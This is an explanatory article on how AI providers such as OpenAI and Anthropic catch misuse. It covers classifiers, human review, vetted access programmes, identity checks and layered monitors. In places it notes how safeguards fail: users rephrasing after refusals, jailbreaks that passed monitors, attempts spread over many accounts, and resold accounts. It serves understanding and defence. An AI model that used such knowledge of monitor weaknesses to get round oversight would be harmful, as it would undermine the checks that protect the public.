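# Abuse detection and account enforcement for AI chat products and APIs

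## What an enforcement pipeline does

Companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish usage rules and run systems to catch people who break the rules. Customers reach a model either through a chat product such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model. In both cases, the provider decides whom to admit, scans traffic for signs of misuse, has staff read some of what the scan flags, and warns, restricts or bans accounts, whose owners can then appeal. This sequence is the enforcement pipeline. Anthropic has reported 11.4 million bans, and at that scale software has to do most of the sorting.

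An enforcement pipeline starts with a misuse classifier, an automated system that scores how likely a prompt, an output or a whole account is to violate the rules. The classifier flags anything that scores above a set threshold. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what action a flag justifies.

### Why providers act on accounts

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal blocks only one answer. The person who asked still has an account and can rephrase the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or try again later.

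OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who came back after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account. The ban probably did little to disrupt the operation, since the user's own reports described hundreds of staff and locally run Chinese models. But the account was still useful to OpenAI's investigators, who traced a hashtag from the status report to posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot.

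A user who can keep trying is also more likely to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts. The test is harsher than real use, because attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier models and OpenAI switched off its production classifiers. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently at that rate, a user with ten tries would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer. Cutting the user off after three tries would lower the chance to 23%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals, but OpenAI scores its multi-turn tests on the same principle, so the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a fixed budget.

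Some requests that a model should not refuse are still a problem because of who sends them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes hacking groups tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that used the company's services to translate technical papers, find coding errors and look up public information. The groups also made more suspicious requests, such as drafting content for phishing campaigns, but a model that refused to translate technical papers would be less useful to many scientists.

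A refusal rule also applies to everyone. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives the example of a chatbot typing "I will kill you", which is unacceptable in a product for children but may be fine in a story. Enforcing rules on individual accounts lets a provider keep the general rule fairly permissive and tighten it for particular people. With Astra, for example, OpenAI switches accounts it assesses as higher risk to a version of the model's behaviour that refuses more. Monitoring also depends on refusals, since each harmful request the model refuses on its own leaves less for monitoring to catch.

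A wrongful ban does more harm than a wrongful refusal, however, because a legitimate user loses access to the service rather than a single answer. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" where knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.

### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (effective 20 November 2026) prohibit violence and terrorism, weapons development, malicious hacking, threats and harassment, promotion of suicide or self-harm, sexual violence, fraud and scams, election interference, and any sexualisation of people under 18. They also prohibit less obvious uses, including academic dishonesty, real-money gambling, political campaigning and "unsolicited safety testing". Employers may not use the services to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Users may not automate high-stakes decisions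 about housing, credit or migration without human review. They also may not use OpenAI's outputs to help train a substitute for its models, a ban that extends to supplying scores, rankings or corrections for the training.

These rules differ in how much of a violation is visible in the text. The text of a sexual story about a child is enough to show that it breaks the rules. An essay on *Hamlet* is academic dishonesty only if a student submits it as their own work, and whether an edited photograph of a real person is allowed may depend on whether that person agreed. A request to probe a network for weaknesses is routine or criminal depending on who owns the network. A classifier that reads only the conversation has no access to these facts.

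Whether a use breaks the rules can also depend on approval. OpenAI allows national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses only after its review, and may exempt specific partners from other restrictions, so the same traffic can be a violation from one customer and permitted from another. Customers who break the rules can lose access or face a lesser sanction. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Users can appeal these decisions.

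### One account from sign-up to appeal

Petra, a hypothetical user, tests the security of other companies' devices for a living. She signs up for ChatGPT with an email address and a credit card. OpenAI knows almost nothing else about her, and it gives her the standard capabilities without the extra ones it reserves for vetted users.

For three weeks she uses the model to write invoices and debug scripts. Then a router manufacturer hires her, and she asks for help turning a known flaw in its firmware into a working attack. The model refuses. She rephrases the request four times, and a classifier flags the conversation. The consequences at this stage are usually mild. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans only for egregious behaviour, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

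Petra has a deadline and keeps trying. Repeated attempts at this kind of work can send an account to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismiss the flag, escalate the case for closer review or find a violation. Signs of imminent violence go through a separate process, which can involve the police. Anthropic's arrangement looks similar from the outside. Its *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes rules and thresholds that trigger automatic actions, and staff who handle edge cases and audit the classifiers.

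Petra's reviewer sees a determined effort to break into a router and no sign of a client. The options short of a ban include extra monitoring, stricter blocking, a restriction on cyber capabilities, and a prompt to apply for trusted access, the programme for vetted users. The reviewer might well choose one of these. If the reviewer bans her instead, OpenAI may also ban her second account, where she keeps her bookkeeping.

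She appeals by email, as described in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, and attaches her contract with the manufacturer. OpenAI may reassess a case when it receives new information, and it reverses the sanction if the appeal succeeds, as hers does. Nobody was careless, but the provider learned of the contract that settled the case only at the last stage, the appeal.

### Chat products and APIs

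In a chat product, the provider deals directly with the person using it. The provider holds the account, the payment details and usually the history, and can send Petra a warning. On the API, the provider deals with a customer, often a company with thousands of users of its own, and may see only their combined traffic. If Petra had used a company's coding assistant, her five requests would have arrived under that company's name, mixed with everyone else's.

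According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, when an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

A safety identifier is a field in each API request that lets the provider block one end user without blocking the customer's other users. The customer scrambles a username or email address into a fixed code (a hash) and sends it with the request, so the provider can recognise the same person again without learning who they are. Anthropic and Meta are among the providers that accept these identifiers, according to *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, documentation from Vercel, which routes requests to several providers.

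The scheme has gaps. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the identifiers but does not require them. A blocked user who opens a new account with the customer gets a new identifier, unless the customer prevents it. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so wrongly blocking one is hard to undo.

Safety identifiers also depend on the API customer being honest. One case that OpenAI published in February 2026 was a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that involved a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The scam included a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service. Its users were the victims, so a safety identifier would have pointed to them rather than the scammers. OpenAI banned the accounts and the API customer.

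The amount of past activity a provider can review also varies. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, according to its *Your data*. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their prompts and outputs and they take on responsibility for their users' conduct. Zero retention makes abuse harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction alone, although some serious risks show only across several. It previewed a system that looks for patterns automatically and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic, by contrast, at first required 30-day retention from business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety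 system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

### Right and wrong flags

Every flag is right or wrong, and so is every decision not to flag, which makes four possible outcomes. Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 really are breaking the rules, and runs a classifier over all of them. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
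| Innocent accounts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that actually violate policy, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of violating accounts that the classifier flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 90 of 288, or about 31%.

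People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision, but the two can give very different impressions of the same classifier. This one has a false-positive rate of 2%, meaning it flags 2% of innocent accounts. But more than two thirds of the accounts it flags are innocent, because innocent accounts far outnumber abusive ones. Petra's account is one of the 198 innocent accounts it flagged.

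If the provider raises the threshold, the classifier flags fewer innocent accounts but misses more violators. It might then flag 70 violators and 40 innocent accounts, which raises precision to 64% and lowers recall to 70%. The same four measures apply to single messages or conversations, but the values will differ, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the company counted.

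A provider also never knows all the figures in the table. It can estimate precision from its reviewers' verdicts on flagged accounts. But the ten violators the classifier missed are among 9,702 innocent accounts, so a reviewer picking unflagged accounts at random would read about 970 for each violator found. Recall is therefore much harder to measure than precision, and companies usually estimate it on test sets they build themselves.

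### From app review to threat reports

OpenAI at first did much of its checking by reviewing the applications that developers built on its API. Developers had to submit their applications, and until October 2022 they had to wait for approval. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT opened to the public, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register applications and turned to "a combination of automated and manual methods" to monitor for violations, according to the changelog of its usage policies.

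The 2023 system card for GPT-4 already describes the present pipeline in outline. OpenAI used classifiers and human reviewers together, and when a user repeatedly sent violating prompts, it issued a warning, temporarily suspended the account or, in severe cases, banned the user. Public threat reports began on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI, working with Microsoft, announced that it had terminated the accounts of five state-affiliated groups. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), a report on propaganda networks, followed that May. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025), the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks by October 2025. That total includes only cases that OpenAI caught and chose to publish, so it doesn't show how many the company missed.

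Since then, providers have layered classifiers, begun monitoring accounts over time, and added more sanctions between a warning and a ban. They have also brought back checks before granting access, mostly for the capabilities that could do the most damage.

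## Deciding who gets access: usage tiers, identity checks and vetted programmes

Most people who use an AI chat product give only an email address and perhaps a payment card. Providers apply stricter checks to customers who want higher usage limits, a stronger model, or fewer refusals in an area such as cybersecurity. They may look at the account's payment record, ask for a government ID, confirm that an organisation exists, or review what the customer plans to do. These checks can supply facts that a classifier cannot find in a conversation, but they also turn away a larger number of honest people.

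### Email, payment and location

A confirmed email address shows that somebody controls a mailbox, and a successful payment shows that a card worked. Neither identifies the user, since the card may belong to an employer or a relative, or be stolen. These checks take most honest users a minute or two, though people without a card that the provider accepts may be limited to the free plan. They mainly help the provider by making it somewhat harder for a banned user to return, since that user needs another mailbox and perhaps another card. Two accounts that share a card are also probably connected.

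Providers also limit service by country, but these limits don't keep everyone out. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, yet the user it linked to Chinese law enforcement had an account. Governments can impose limits too. In June 2026, the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release, according to Techzine. A provider can comply with such an order only if it can tell who is foreign, and Techzine suggested that Anthropic's new right to demand ID might be a way to make the models available again.

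### Usage tiers

A rate limit caps how many requests, or how much text, a customer can send in a given time. Providers sort API customers into usage tiers and raise the limits at higher tiers. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Google's documentation for its Gemini API each describe a different way to move up a tier.

| Provider | How a customer reaches the highest standard tier | Spending cap there |
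|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI | $500 in total credit purchases | $200,000 a month |
| Google | $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first one | $20,000 to over $100,000 |
| Anthropic | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 a month |

OpenAI used to count account age as well. Under the older rules quoted in a forum thread, *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, the top tier required $1,000 and at least 30 days. In October 2025, Anthropic moved customers up as soon as their deposits reached a threshold, which was $400 for the highest numbered tier, according to an older version of its *Rate limits*. Purchases no longer move customers up, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, and new organisations may start in an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud.

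The $500 needed to reach OpenAI's top tier is a weak barrier because it buys API credits, so an abuser who planned to spend that much anyway pays nothing extra. Google's waiting period is a stronger barrier, because someone who loses a top-tier account to a ban has to wait 30 days before a new billing account qualifies. But an honest start-up whose product takes off in its first week also has to wait or ask for an exception.

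Rate limits matter most for misuse that needs volume, such as spam or copying a model by collecting its outputs. OpenAI's lowest paid tier, which costs $5 to reach, allows 5,000 requests a minute to Astra. The top tier allows 15,000, but someone who wants one working exploit doesn't need that many. A customer's purpose can't be inferred from a higher tier, and OpenAI handles permission to use particular models separately.

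### Government ID

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking API organisations for a government ID in return for access to advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. The rule now looks tighter, because under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* a person can verify only one account or organisation, and attempting more can lead to a block.

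The applicant photographs a physical, unexpired identity document and may also have to take a selfie for comparison. A match is decent evidence that the person on the document was present for the check, but it doesn't show what that person intends to do or who will use the account later. The check probably helps the provider mainly by making bans harder to evade, since faces and passports are harder to replace than email addresses.

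Identity checks mostly burden people who lack accepted documents. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries and territories it supports, and it refuses photocopies, temporary paper licences and digital driving licences. A small mistake can also be hard to undo. A developer who posted on OpenAI's forum as ryanlldridge had submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical ID. OpenAI rejected it, then told the developer that verification was not available to the organisation. OpenAI doesn't override results by hand or explain individual decisions, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions. A customer who fails keeps any existing access.

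Anthropic's 2026 checks are similar but more lenient, as a user gets several attempts and can then ask staff to review the case. A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July allows the company to demand ID from users of its Free, Pro and Max plans. Techzine noted that the policy didn't explain when this would happen. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* is only a little more specific, mentioning certain capabilities, routine integrity checks and legal compliance. Persona, an outside company, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

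A provider that needs only one fact about a user can ask for less information. Anthropic lets adults prove their age through another company, Yoti, which can estimate it from a selfie without any ID and sends Anthropic only a pass or a fail. It's hard to see how a similarly limited check could prove that someone is a professional penetration tester.

### Organisations and their plans

Checks on organisations start with paperwork. OpenAI may ask for a legal name, a registered address, a tax or registration number and evidence that the applicant can act for the business, and may compare the answers with official records. This shows a provider that the organisation exists and has somebody to hold responsible. But a shell company with genuine paperwork would pass, and a respectable company can employ someone with bad intentions. A large firm can complete the paperwork in an afternoon, while a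 freelancer or an informal research group may have no registration number to give.

The strictest check is a review of the intended use, and it is the only one that would have helped Petra, the freelance tester whose contract OpenAI saw only when she appealed. A reviewer can ask in advance who the client is and what the work involves, but a provider can verify a tester's certificates far more easily than their plans. Anthropic, for example, requires in-house teams that want help with offensive work to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is useful to have on record, but it still relies on the applicant telling the truth.

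### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to prove they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

The programme now has two tiers, according to OpenAI's overview of Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, sorting vulnerabilities by urgency and checking patches, and organisations and individual adults can apply. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, exploit development and red-teaming (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weak points). Red also gives access to models specialised for cyber work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. Only businesses can apply for Red, though OpenAI says some individuals may have access as an exception.

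An individual needs a paid plan, a successful ID check and a physical security key (a small device that confirms each sign-in). OpenAI also switches off passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery on these accounts. That makes a stolen password useless, but a member who loses every key may lose the account for good. After a business is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects.

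Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell the access, build it into a product or pass it to customers. The usage policies and monitoring still apply, and OpenAI says it is taking extra steps to restrict access by high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions.

OpenAI measured the effect of Blue by comparing how often its models completed security tasks with and without it.

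| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof of concept is code that shows an attacker could exploit a flaw, and defenders use it to decide what to fix first. Astra almost never completed one on standard settings but nearly always did with Blue. Both models' completion rates for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities rose to 100% with Blue.

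On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5%. OpenAI considers this consistent with its aim of opening up authorised defence while blocking the rest. That seems plausible, but the completion rate alone doesn't show how many blocks were unnecessary. That depends on how many of the other requests a qualified defender might legitimately have made.

The Astra figures for Blue are also for a combination that Blue members can't currently use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, promised advanced cyber work on Astra to a small group of testers first, and access through Blue later. In late November, Blue members were still waiting. When they choose Astra, they get its standard safeguards, and only Red reduces its refusals. OpenAI says it is working on extending the reduced refusals to Blue.

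For now, the GPT-5.6 Sol column is the better guide to what Blue offers, because Blue does reduce refusals on that model. But OpenAI now lists proof-of-concept development among the uses intended for Red, so the model could do work for a Blue member that the member's approval may not cover.

### OpenAI's biology programme

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme admits only organisations. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove who they are, show that they can act for their organisation, and describe research that fits its mission. Legitimate uses include vaccine development, genomics, biosafety work and supervised teaching.

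OpenAI lets its ordinary models give approved organisations dual-use answers that it withholds from the public. Outside the programme, its monitors restrict help with tasks such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. OpenAI still monitors members and blocks the most dangerous categories for them too. Access to GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI's *Request access* describes as the company's most capable model for life-sciences research, requires a separate application.

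The biology terms require more of the institution than Daybreak's individual route does. OpenAI asks about channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if its use of the access breaks the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to do so. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

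### Glasswing, Anthropic's verification programme and Microsoft

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic meant the programme, Project Glasswing, to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In June, Anthropic announced that 150 more organisations would join, as SC Media reported. About a week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which made a Mythos-class model generally available but blocked dual-use cyber work.

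Glasswing is a programme for selected organisations, but customers on any paid plan can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. It had a single level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic split it into three tiers and extended it to Mythos models. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
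| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Anthropic asks for unusually specific evidence from firms applying to the Red Team tier. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference, test report or work contract. The one-year rule makes it harder to qualify with a newly created shell company. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier.

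Anthropic aims to answer Defense applicants in two days and Red Team applicants in two weeks, though heavy demand has made the Red Team queue longer. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier in the meantime, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Members generally must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work.

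Since August, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product have also been able to run Mythos 5 over their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. They never prompt the model, so they can't ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic reasons that direct access carries most of the risk, and that a malicious user can do much less with a fixed-purpose tool. This approach seems right for teams that want patches, and it avoids a lot of vetting, but it does little for penetration testers, whose job is to try things that nobody planned for.

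Microsoft's Limited Access policy predates all of these programmes. Microsoft applied it to facial recognition on its Azure cloud in 2022, requiring customers to apply and to keep to approved uses. When it began selling OpenAI's models through Azure, it required an application for those too, and later kept the requirement mainly for customers who wanted looser content filters or less abuse monitoring. Microsoft could therefore treat approval as a reason to monitor a customer less, whereas Anthropic generally requires log retention in exchange for looser safeguards.

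### The case for vetting, and who loses by it

Astra's figures are a good argument for vetting, which lets OpenAI avoid choosing one setting for everybody. With a single setting, it could refuse nearly all proof-of-concept work, most of which may well come from defenders, or complete nearly all of it for anyone with a credit card.

The benefit depends on how well the checks separate honest applicants from malicious ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them mean harm. A strict review admits 5 of the 100 and 80% of the honest applicants. The share of members who mean harm falls from 1% to about 0.06%, but the review also rejects 1,980 honest people to stop 95 malicious ones, or about 21 for each. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage one malicious member could do and how much the rejected people lose. It probably is for help with attacks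 on power grids. The case is weaker for everyday malware analysis, so both companies ask for less there.

Independent researchers are among those most likely to miss out on access. Petra, working alone, could apply for Daybreak Blue and for Anthropic's Defense tier, but both companies close their exploit development tiers to individuals. If she registered a one-woman testing firm, Anthropic's route for small firms would still require a second certified tester. The firm could instead qualify if it had been publicly credited with finding a vulnerability. She would then need separate approval to work for clients, because Anthropic's tiers cover only internal work by default. OpenAI's rules are easier on this point, since they allow her to test a client's systems with explicit permission.

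In biology, individuals can't apply. In the post *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* on OpenAI's forum, an academic objects that useful scientific help should not depend on belonging to selected institutions. The academic's work includes genomics and teaching, which OpenAI lists among legitimate uses. But a university has to apply, name someone to oversee the access and perhaps accept the liability clause, and it may not do all that for one laboratory.

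Scientists who stay outside a vetted programme can still use the ordinary model, so they lose less than they would under a ban, but its safeguards block some harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before release, found that the model's safeguards allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

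OpenAI and Anthropic have done more to lower the price of access than to ease the credential requirements. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for subsidies, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. Neither scheme helps people whose only ID is digital or whose country OpenAI doesn't support.

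### Stolen, shared and resold access

Vetting checks a person or organisation at the time of the review. Afterwards, someone can steal the account, a colleague can borrow it, or the owner can sell it. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes both compromised trusted identities and trusted users who go beyond their approved work.

Many of the conditions described above make more sense as protection against theft than as checks on whether a user is trustworthy. Physical keys protect against most password theft. Anthropic caps the number of users in its higher tiers. If an API customer exceeds the cap, Anthropic suspends the programme in all of that customer's workspaces. From 15 December 2026 it will also stop Defense members from using long-lived API keys, which work for anyone who copies them. OpenAI checks requests to GPT-6 Cyber against a list of approved network addresses.

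Such measures do much less against a member who sells access willingly, and a market for accounts already exists. In 2023, the security firm Group-IB found more than 100,000 malware-infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins among data for sale on criminal marketplaces. Those were ordinary accounts, and it is unclear how many verified ones are sold today. Verified accounts should become more valuable to sell as providers reserve more capabilities for verified users. OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person restricts how much any one seller can offer, and its ban on resale gives it grounds to remove any sellers it finds.

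Finding them is difficult because most flags would again fall on innocent accounts. If the classifier from the first section scanned the 7,925 members admitted in the example above, it would produce about 163 flags, only four or five of them correct. The real ratio could be worse, since honest members of a cyber programme routinely write exploits and their traffic looks much like an attacker's. A provider that relaxed monitoring for vetted customers would avoid most of those false alarms but would be slow to notice when one of the accounts had a new owner.

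## Flagging traffic with layers of classifiers

Even a well-vetted account can be used for abuse, so providers also scan traffic. They use several kinds of detector because some misuse copies material that investigators have already catalogued, some is easy to spot from its subject, and some can be detected only by a system that can interpret the request about as well as a specialist could. Detectors of this last kind are expensive to run, so providers run cheaper ones on all traffic and use the expensive ones only on traffic that looks suspicious.

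### Known images and new ones

Hash-matching is the simplest detector. Software computes a hash of each uploaded image and looks it up in a database of hashes from known illegal images. The check takes little compute, and a match is strong evidence that doesn't require guessing the user's intent. But it can't catch an image that nobody has catalogued. Blocklists apply the same idea to items such as web addresses or search terms, and users can often evade them by changing the wording.

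OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists both among the company's tools against child sexual abuse material. The blocklists come from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. OpenAI also uses Safer, a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn. Such a classifier learns from examples, so it can recognise abuse in an image that no database contains.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives an idea of how much each detector contributes. From January to June 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects them in the United States. Hash-matching accounted for 12,614 (84%) and a classifier for new material for 2,018 (13%). Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. The published categories don't account for the other 254.

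The classifier is probably more valuable than its 13% suggests, since hash-matching would have missed what it found, and some of the new images may show ongoing abuse. But the figures count only what Anthropic reported, so they don't show how much material both detectors missed or how many of the classifier's 2,018 reports were mistaken.

### Detectors for text

People can ask for help with a weapon in so many ways that a list of known phrases is of little use. A topical classifier is a small, fast model that sorts conversations by topic. It might flag every biology conversation for closer inspection, without distinguishing vaccine work from weapons work.

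A provider can make that distinction with a reasoning model, which receives a written policy along with the conversation and works out step by step which rule applies. It can make much finer distinctions than a topical classifier, but it is slower and costs more to run.

An activation classifier uses activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers that the model writing the answer computes for every token (a word or part of a word). The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm.

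A probe takes almost no extra compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would add about 8 billion. But activations differ between models, so developers have to train a new probe for each one.

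### Why the first layer is cheap

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic also tested how much a provider saves by running a cheap classifier first and sending only the traffic it flags to an expensive one. In one version of their system, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the pair costs 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units, which is less than half the cost of running the second classifier on everything.

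The first classifier accounted for about 77% of that remaining compute. The researchers then replaced it with a probe that passed on 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the compute to about 0.055 in the same units, an eighth of what it was.

The second layer can also clear innocent exchanges that the first layer flags, so the provider can set the first threshold low. But violations that the first layer misses never reach the second. If the first layer catches 95% of violations and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the pair catches only 85.5%.

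### One biology question in GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-tier system of this kind. If a graduate student asks GPT-5 why the respiratory virus she studies is growing poorly in her cell cultures, the first tier, a topical classifier, labels the subject as biology and passes the exchange to the second tier. It would not pass on a question about her mortgage.

The second tier is a reasoning model that sorts the response into one of the categories in OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats. The most important are:

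- **Biological weaponisation:** help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting round the screening of DNA orders.
- **High-risk dual use:** help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, growth or release of a self-replicating agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
- **Low-risk dual use:** general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse requests in the first category and to avoid detailed, actionable help with dual-use topics. It will probably give the student a general account of why viruses grow poorly, which the monitor should classify as low-risk and let through. If GPT-5 instead wrote a detailed fix for her protocol, the monitor should block it as high-risk. Her honesty would not change this, because the categories depend on what the answer would let someone do.

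The system scans the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final output, so one question can go through several checks. On the API, if OpenAI has already flagged an end user, it may withhold output from them until the check finishes. In other cases, it may run the check while the model is answering and stop the answer partway.

### What OpenAI's 2025 tests found

OpenAI built these monitors for an earlier product and reused them for GPT-5 without retesting them. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains how OpenAI measured them.

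| Monitor | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Topical classifier | Conversations resembling real traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately hard cases | 0.838 | 0.647 |

OpenAI chose a threshold for the topical classifier that would catch at least 95% of biology content. About a quarter of what it flagged was not about biology, which mostly wasted computing time. The labels for this test were synthetic, so they may have contained mistakes.

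The reasoning monitor's errors mattered more because it could block an answer. OpenAI tested it on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) that had got past an earlier version, and on borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biologists labelled each example. The monitor missed about 16% of the violations, and about 35% of its flags were wrong. Ordinary traffic contains easier cases but far fewer violations, so the share of wrong flags there could have been higher or lower.

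Tests of the whole system gave more encouraging results. Nineteen biologists with PhDs spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 through the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information of practical use for a weapon, and that the monitor would have blocked all three.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with access to the monitor's design and reasoning, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI was patching it when it published the card. The company argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned. That seems right for someone using one account, but less so for someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts.

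### Pausing the answer in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since added activation classifiers, first for GPT-5.6 Sol and a related model, Terra, and then for Astra in September 2026. These classifiers run while the model generates text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text reaching the user and runs a separate check on whether the content is harmful. The system then stops the answer if it is harmful and resumes it if not.

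Because of the pause, a false alarm briefly delays an innocent user's answer instead of blocking it. OpenAI uses this system only for higher-risk cases. Conversations that still look concerning go on to a reasoning model.

All Astra conversations also pass through a two-tier system that now covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. The first tier combines activation-based topical classifiers with an updated version of the older kind. If any of them flags an exchange, it goes to the second tier, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI has published for judging content against a written policy. The second tier blocks some dual-use work that Astra might otherwise do, such as developing chains of exploits for someone without trusted access. It could therefore block an answer that Astra would have given Petra, the freelance tester.

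OpenAI says the reasoning monitor performs about as well in offline tests as the one for GPT-5.5. SecureBio's outside test better shows the combined effect of the model and its safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As mentioned earlier, more harmless requests were also blocked.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

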